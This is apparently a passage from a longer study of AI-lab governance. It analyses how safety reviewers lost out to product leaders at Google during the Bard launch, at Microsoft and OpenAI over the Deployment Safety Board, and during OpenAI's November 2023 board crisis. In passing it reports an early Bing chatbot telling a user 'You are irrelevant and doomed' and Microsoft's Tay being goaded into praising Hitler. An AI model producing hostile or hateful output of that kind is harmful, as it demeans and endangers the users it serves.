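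When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbot the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

Other engineers shared their frustration. In *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, employees said colleagues had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search. Some blamed the safety process, which they thought kept new technology off the market to avoid bad publicity. Several top researchers left to start their own companies.

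It is less clear that the reviewers stopped the chatbot. Former staff describe refusals by executives, and none identifies a reviewer who blocked it. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

The executives had commercial reasons for caution too. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarized. Executives also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Until late 2022, the ethics staff and the people protecting the search business could both favour holding the chatbot back, though for different reasons.

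### What Gebru's departure did to the ethics team

Google also had a research team, Ethical AI, that studied the harms such systems might cause. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led it. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, which Google denies. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, draws on interviews with 18 current and former employees. More than a dozen current and former employees called the two departures a significant turning point. Samy Bengio, who had overseen the pair's work, and several other researchers later left for competitors. Google reorganized its responsible AI staff under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, who promised to double the size of the ethics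 team. But one former employee who asked to work on fairness said that managers discouraged it as a distraction from "real work", and that this affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher, called it "a scary time". The ethics staff slowed the company down because their job was to say when a product wasn't ready for the public.

Gebru doubts that the team had much influence even before the departures. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told the Post. Whether the departures weakened the ethics staff or the staff was already weak, the people who stayed were in a poor position to resist a launch that the chief executive wanted.

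### The alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google at first remained cautious in public. At a conference on 5 December, James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that the company had to be thoughtful about the risks (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At a staff meeting that month, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. According to AI News, citing CNBC, Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google's models were just as capable, but that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more reputation to lose.

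According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's whole agenda then changed in nine days. Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately and turned to Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win the support of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who were usually cautious about new technology. Four of Walker's employees had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on product safety. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Walker told them that the agenda had changed and that they needed new slides.

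Jen Gennai attended Walker's meeting with the council. She directed Responsible Innovation, the group that reviewed products against the AI principles. In a recording that the New York Times obtained, she summed up his message to the executives as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." By her account, some executives said they would maintain safety standards, but Walker told them to fast-track AI projects.

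Google's managers called the situation a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders had also decided to call the products "experiments" so that the public might forgive their faults.

Gennai explained the new standard to her group in December. Google scored products on several measures of readiness, and a product still needed 100 percent on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said a product might not have to reach 99 percent, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

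### Two reviewers advise against Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot in the Bing search engine, and said it would release Bard widely in the coming weeks. One employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. A message on an internal forum asking the company not to launch Bard drew nearly 7,000 views, and many readers agreed with it.

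In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They thought the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

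Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration." Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled the evaluation. She told Bloomberg that the decision hadn't been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

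In her reported answers, Gennai does not deny that she took the recommendation out, but she disputes that it belonged there and that she made the risks look smaller. An outsider would need both versions of the document to settle whether she played down the risks. Whether the recommendation belonged there matters more for how the decision was made. Calling Bard an experiment made it easier to excuse in public, and on Gennai's account it also meant that the reviewers could list dangers without advising anyone to stop. The senior leaders could still have refused, but they would have had to reach that conclusion themselves, after the chief executive had made his wishes plain. Bendor and Hammond thought that subordinates could gain power over a leader by controlling what he hears. Here, a manager between the reviewers and the leaders may have filtered the advice in the direction the chief executive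 already favoured.

Bloomberg's sources said ethics staff had lost influence more widely, and that managers had told them not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI tools. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. At least three people had left the responsible AI team in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams. Some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

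Most of Google's critics quoted in the two April reports are anonymous, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. The reports may also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But Gennai's own statements support much of the story. She confirmed that the company was pushing for speed, that she had changed the evaluation and that senior leaders had made the final decision.

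### Ethics teams at other companies

Three interview studies suggest that Google's reviewers were in a common position. The closest in time is *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), for which Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States from February to July 2023. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years, and most were engineers, product managers or researchers. The companies are anonymous, so Google may or may not have been one of them.

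Many of these people struggled to get access to the products they were supposed to assess. One team had to write its own scripts to collect a product's output because the product team hadn't provided a connection that matched what users would see. A product manager said colleagues sometimes kept release dates secret. Resources depended on the goodwill of executives. One interviewee said such a team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interviews.

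Ethics staff had much more say over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix could delay the launch or remove a feature. Ahlawat and colleagues write that "product makes the final call." A scientist who joined a major launch three months before the shipping date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Formal procedures helped ethics teams in negotiations, but those teams still did not own the product.

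Many interviewees accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as supplying good information for product managers to weigh against cost and usefulness. Gennai's view of the reviewers' role was therefore not unusual, even among reviewers. One interviewee also approved of marketing a new technology as very experimental, because this left "room for it to mess up" and made it easier to release.

Ethics teams had more power when lawyers or managers backed them. A company lawyer could override reluctant executives by calling a change a legal requirement. During elections or a public scandal, managers let ethics staff change models quickly, and some of those changes lasted. One product manager said that without a legal risk or a crisis, a fairness fix that hurt the product had "virtually no way" of getting done.

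*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former members of responsible AI initiatives at technology companies, plus four with machine learning staff who had no such role. Product teams were usually friendly, and many people said they were happy to help. But the ethics workers lacked authority and resources because leaders didn't back them, and work that might stall a launch was liable to go undone. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from the colleagues who knew how a product worked. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds.

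The earliest of the three, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), is based on interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI or fairness projects in industry. They most often described a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. They wanted companies to look for harms in advance and to count effects on society among their results. Participants at a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented early findings recommended giving people at several levels the ability to veto, which the two reviewers of Bard did not have.

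Nearly all of these interviewees worked on ethics, and a product manager might remember the same meetings differently. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25 interviewees, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The studies therefore can't show how often ethics teams lose, but they do show that people were complaining about these teams' weak authority before ChatGPT was released.

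### The same company with a new rival

If ethics staff had so little authority before 2022, their objections alone can't explain why Google held back Meena and LaMDA. Gebru thinks Google was slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened search. If she is right, the reviewers got their way in 2020 because the executives agreed with them, and lost in 2023 because the executives had changed their minds.

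The timing supports her. Google had the same chief executive, the same written principles and much the same review staff in both periods, and the models can't have become much safer in nine days. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, predicted the change before Bard appeared. He told TheWrap, in *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if ChatGPT ever became a real threat.

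But the comparison over the full three years is harder to make, because the product had changed too. LaMDA had more data and computing power than Meena, and Google said it had improved the model's safety and accuracy. Bard also had filters on its answers and, according to Google, trained staff who examined the answers that users flagged. A limited trial might therefore have been justified in 2023 even if refusing a release was right in 2020.

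Google was also moving towards a release before ChatGPT came out. It let consumers try a restricted version of LaMDA in August 2022, and Lemoine said Google had planned a full release by the end of that year. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, later claimed in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that Google had nearly launched first. Neither man is neutral, since Google had fired Lemoine and Suleyman works for a competitor. But if they are right, Google would have released some chatbot anyway. ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in the shortened reviews and the lower fairness score than in the release.

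Of the six predictions, *Shock* fits best. A competitor's launch changed the company's course within weeks, after years of memos from engineers had failed to get a chatbot released. In 2023, neither a protest that thousands of colleagues read nor a formal recommendation stopped the release. The small-scale half of *Exit* also fits. Shazeer was about as hard to replace as a researcher can be, but his leaving with De Freitas didn't get the chatbot released and removed two of its strongest advocates. That also counts against a simple version of *Dependence*, though Google depended far more on search advertising, which stood to gain from caution before ChatGPT and from speed afterwards.

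This case is only a weak test of *Consent*, since Google did not need the reviewers' agreement. Whether it supports *Default* depends on when the dispute began. In early December 2022, a chatbot stayed unreleased unless somebody approved it, and the product side overcame that default with an order from the chief executive. By March, the company had announced Bard, and anyone who wanted to stop it needed a decision to block the release.

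The launch does not seem to have been a *compromise* with the two reviewers. Google did open Bard to only some users, and it credits the internal debates for this caution. But by Bloomberg's account, its leaders had chosen the "experiment" label in December, three months before the reviewers asked for a halt. There is no sign that the reviewers' recommendation delayed the launch.

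## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2022 to 2023: disputes over which models had to be reviewed

The two reviewers at Google could advise against Bard, but nobody needed their consent. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on what looked like a stronger check, a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review risky models before public release. Two disputes over whether a model had to go to the board have since become public, mostly through former OpenAI employees. Hardly anyone in either dispute claimed that the model itself was dangerous.

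### The joint board

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplies the computing power for its models. In return, Microsoft got the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including the Bing search engine, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes. The same model could therefore reach the public through either company, which is a good reason to review it jointly.

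Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies established the process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one is due for review before it is first released or built into a product. Staff from both companies document which risks they looked for, how they measured them and what they did about them. Microsoft said that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process, and that it separately reviewed the safety of the finished product.

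In that description, Microsoft doesn't say who sat on the board, how many members each company had, or what happened if they disagreed. It also doesn't say that the board could stop a release. People who discuss the board refer to its "approval", as if a launch needed it, but none of the public accounts used here explains what would have followed a refusal, or whether OpenAI's members could have held back a Microsoft product.

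*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the closest thing to a refusal. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. It may have rejected the other two or not yet considered them.

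OpenAI was much clearer about a later body, its Safety and Security Committee. When the company made the committee independent in September 2024, Fortune (2024) named members and reported that the committee had the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were dealt with.

### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times report. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and by his account it did nothing to stop a wider release. In his experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

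Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India named Gupta had a hostile conversation with an early version of the Bing chatbot, months before its public launch in February 2023. The chatbot told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It is unclear from Fortune's account whether the chatbot was using GPT-4. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India.

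Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's account, telling the Times that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. His reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's process began in 2021 and had covered GPT-4, unless the companies had merely renamed the board.

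Microsoft later confirmed, despite the earlier denial, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam is a regional Indian outlet summarizing a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, but sworn testimony also indicates that the test took place. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it.

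It is less clear what OpenAI knew beforehand. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. A June 2023 Wall Street Journal story, relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, similarly reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing. If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew about it, but in Kokotajlo's account the safety board learned of it from complaints. The people who gave the warning may not have been on the board.

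Madhyamam reports that one of OpenAI's directors, Tasha McCauley, found out about the test informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It isn't clear from the summary whether he knew about the test by then, and if he didn't, his silence means little. The directors later came to distrust him for several reasons and removed him in November 2023, though he returned days later. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company had "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

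### Why a harmless model could still matter

Campbell did not think the model in India was a huge risk. But according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety processes that people knew others were following.

Microsoft could have asked the safety board to approve a limited trial. Someone at the company could reply that the test served its purpose. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of the chatbot's odd behaviour after the public launch that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." That is a fair argument for trying a model on a limited number of users, but not for doing so without asking the board first.

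Campbell's worry about precedent is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose Microsoft expects a review to delay a test by 6 weeks. If it skips the review, there is an even chance that the safety board will find out, and the resulting trouble would be as bad for Microsoft as a 4-week delay. The expected loss from skipping is ½ × 4 = 2 weeks, against 6 for complying, so Microsoft skips. It has a reason to comply only if

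*q* × *c* ≥ *d*,

where *q* is the chance of discovery, *c* is the loss if the board finds out, and *d* is the delay that a review would cause. With an even chance of discovery, *c* would have to be at least 12 weeks. If the board finds out and does nothing, *c* is zero, and skipping pays whenever a review causes any delay at all.

According to Kokotajlo, that is what the board did. Anyone who watched would have lowered their estimate of *c* for the next model too, and that model might be dangerous. The arithmetic leaves out the wish to keep a promise or avoid a scandal. Those motives may often be enough, but if they always were, the companies would not have needed a joint board.

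The same reasoning limits the *Consent* prediction. In the earlier delay example, a safety team with a veto got the full 12 weeks it wanted, but only because every launch had to go through it. If the product side decides which launches need review, it can keep the difficult ones from the safety team. This is also easier than overriding a veto, because the product side has no refusal to explain if a model never reaches the board.

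The board's inaction also fits *Default*. Once Bing was running in India, the test continued unless somebody stopped it, and nobody did.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's staff were under strong pressure to ship OpenAI's models. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and a separate ethics and society team of engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams apply them. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the main account of what happened to the ethics and society team. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven.

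John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the cut in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing staff very hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern about harm to society. "I don't think I will," he replied, explaining that the pressures were still there. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, since more of the work would now happen inside the product teams. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

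Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and thanked the team for its "trailblazing work". It eliminated the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees, so the decision may not have been a punishment for raising objections. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on AI risks.

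Moving reviewers into product teams can improve reviews. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics staff who could barely get access to the products they were meant to assess. A reviewer inside the product team at least sees the product early, but then works for a manager with a launch date. One former employee also said that people would read the official principles without knowing how to apply them, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

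The team had already seen the limits of its influence in 2022, when it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium produced images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees said Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address concerns in the memo, which it could have done without adopting either suggestion.

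Some of the executives pressing for speed were also responsible for caution. In its 2023 paper for the summit, Microsoft named Scott as co-chair of its Responsible AI Council, which brings senior staff together to "confront difficult questions". He could plausibly have held both concerns sincerely, but a reviewer who appealed to the council against pressure from Scott would have been appealing to a body he co-chaired.

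### An exemption the general counsel did not confirm

The second dispute took place within OpenAI. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer until 2024, said in a video deposition for Musk v. Altman that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and concluded that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). By her account, she then had the model reviewed anyway.

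Murati said "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, according to The Verge's coverage, as reported in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

Neither of those reports names the model. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described what seems to be the same episode to an expert witness, and he named GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. That contradicts Murati on whether the review took place. Her account is better evidence on this point because she was there, while Molo was paid to make the case against Altman.

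The witnesses had interests too. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Murati now runs another. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023. OpenAI's general answer, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, is that Musk sued mainly to undermine a rival. Its lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. Neither answer addresses what Altman told Murati about the legal department.

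The exemption had a plausible rationale. If the thresholds concern what a model can do, a lawyer might reasonably ask whether a cheaper version of an already reviewed model has crossed a new one. Whoever answers such questions controls how much the board's consent matters. In this case the answer supposedly came from the legal department, and Murati had only the chief executive's word for that until she checked.

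Murati's insistence worked partly because, by her account, she caught the discrepancy while the company could still send the model for review, so skipping the board no longer saved any time. In India, the safety board learned of the test after it had begun, when the product side already had what it wanted.

Murati's position probably helped as well. She managed the engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, and was OpenAI's main contact for the Microsoft partnership, according to Antena 3. To release the model without a review, Altman would have had to overrule the person in charge of building it, who knew that the general counsel did not back him up. A junior evaluator who heard the same thing from the chief executive might not have dared to ask Kwon. If Kwon had confirmed the exemption,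 Murati would have had much weaker grounds for objecting.

She ran both the product teams and the safety teams, so an analyst could not have predicted from her position alone which side she would take. The reports of her testimony do not give the review's length or findings, so it is unclear whether the review delayed the launch.

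## OpenAI, November 2023: the board removes the chief executive and staff bring him back

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's directors received a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, which included Murati's complaint that he had misled her about the Deployment Safety Board. The directors dismissed him on Friday 17 November. By late Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

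Testimony from the Musk lawsuit supports part of the view that those five days were a failed attempt by the safety side to stop the product side, but nothing in it suggests that the directors were trying to delay a model.

### Who could do what

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people even at unfamiliar tasks, benefits everyone. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital but left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization. When it announced the chief executive's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity, so they would not lose money on their own shares if they put the mission first.

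Three of the board's six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology. Any four directors formed a majority.

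| Player | Could do | Needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent | A successor whom the staff would follow |
| Altman | Run the company; influence what the directors heard about it | The confidence of a majority of directors |
| Sutskever | Vote, and vouch for complaints from inside the company | Three more votes, and evidence |
| Microsoft | Supply money and computing power; hire OpenAI's people | OpenAI's models and researchers |
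| Staff | Leave together | Somewhere to go |

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied most of OpenAI's cash and computing power and had delivered only part of the $13 billion it had committed, according to Fortune (2023). The magazine's Jeremy Kahn called the structure "basically a time bomb" because this dependence gave Microsoft informal control over OpenAI.

The staff had money at stake. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which was in its final stages and could have closed the following month. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put the amount on offer at up to $1 billion, possibly more. Divided equally among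 about 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. Actual payments would have been much more unequal, and other shareholders could sell too, but many employees stood to lose a life-changing sum.

### The memo and the majority

In a deposition for the Musk lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the dismissal. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that time came when several directors left in quick succession, for various reasons. The departures left Altman's friends without a majority, so the dismissal became possible without anyone having to change a director's mind.

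By Sutskever's account, the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, discussed Altman with him, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots to support what he was telling them. Sutskever's memo included screenshots, most or all of them from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss him. He sent the memo only to the three directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

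The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. For the section on the Deployment Safety Board, Sutskever relied on Murati and never spoke to Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that board. He had also repeated a story about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which Murati had heard from another executive, and had not checked it with that executive. He said he learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the experience. He had suggested several people for the directors to question, but did not know whether the directors had questioned them.

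The directors had their own grievances. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that they had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said, according to Zeff (2024) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. In October 2023, two executives brought screenshots to the board and said they could not trust him.

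The same month, Toner co-published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's. She told the podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever's deposition suggests that the safety camp was not fully united. He testified that he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

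### Five days

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive. They had told nobody except their lawyers, Toner said, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned that evening, according to Fortune (2023).

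Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", a phrase from the New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. He spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. On one call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares expected the sale to fall through or go ahead at a lower price.

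That weekend the directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about it, but he did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. The Information pointed out that Dario Amodei might have ended up running OpenAI, which he had left in 2020. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner, though he couldn't say for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger.

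Meanwhile Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, had moved to rehire him, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said they stood by their decision to remove Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages, made public by the trial, that Murati and Altman exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some new arrangement, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. At about half past two in the morning he asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati replied, "Directionally very bad."

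Nadella had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman at Microsoft. On Monday a staff letter to the board began to circulate, with Murati's name at the top. The signatories said they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. They would do so "imminently" unless the board appointed two new independent directors, every current director then resigned, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures. By the end of the day the count was 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it had obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

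Sutskever signed too. He wrote on X that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do everything he could to reunite the company. The other three directors held out for another day, then agreed late on Tuesday to Altman's return.

The staff got only part of what they had demanded. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new board was a resultant in Allison's sense, since nobody had proposed it on Friday.

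### Why the threat to leave was credible

A director might reasonably have suspected that the signatories were bluffing. Signing the letter was easy, and it said only that they "may choose" to resign. If they had all left, they would have wrecked the company whose shares they were hoping to sell.

Microsoft's offer made that much less likely. People who want to resign in protest usually have to find new jobs one at a time, and the first to leave can't be sure anyone will follow. Microsoft instead offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, under the same leaders. It also had the computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

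An example with invented numbers shows how much such an offer can matter. Suppose that staying at OpenAI without Altman is worth 40 to an employee if all her colleagues stay, and that this falls steadily to 5 if they all leave. If a share *s* of them leaves, staying is worth 40 − 35*s*. If a job elsewhere is worth *m*, she is better off leaving when

*s* > (40 − *m*) / 35.

Suppose *m* is 10 without a joint offer, because she would have to search for a job and would lose her team. She then leaves only if more than 86 percent of her colleagues do. If Microsoft's offer raises *m* to 30, she leaves once 29 percent do. The first 500 signatures came to about 65 percent of the staff, enough for her to leave only if she has Microsoft's offer. As the number of signatures grew, staying also looked worse to anyone who hadn't signed.

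Some employees had already left, and Altman thanked three researchers for rejoining OpenAI in the message it published announcing his return. He also said that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us" and that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Staff could have gone to other companies too, and on Monday Murati had asked Nadella for a public show of support because she was afraid of losing researchers to Google DeepMind or to Musk.

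The letter is less reliable as evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. Toner said employees had been told that the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction. She also said they had a lot of money at stake in the share sale and were afraid to cross Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people. She was defending her own decision, but the money and the fear could easily have swayed someone who had doubts about him. An employee could also have thought Altman dishonest and still signed to save the company.

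However, the threat to quit had little force against directors who owned no shares and believed that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, and Toner answered that destroying it would be consistent with the mission.

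Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work on AGI. Altman would have gone on leading most of the same researchers inside Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority. Even a director whose only aim was to keep him away from AGI would have gained nothing by holding out. This may be why the last three directors gave in, though they have publicly explained the dismissal much more than their decision to let him return.

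### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. He said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In the deposition, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's destruction would serve its mission, but that it "definitely" would not have done so that November. He was also unhappy at the prospect of a merger with Anthropic.

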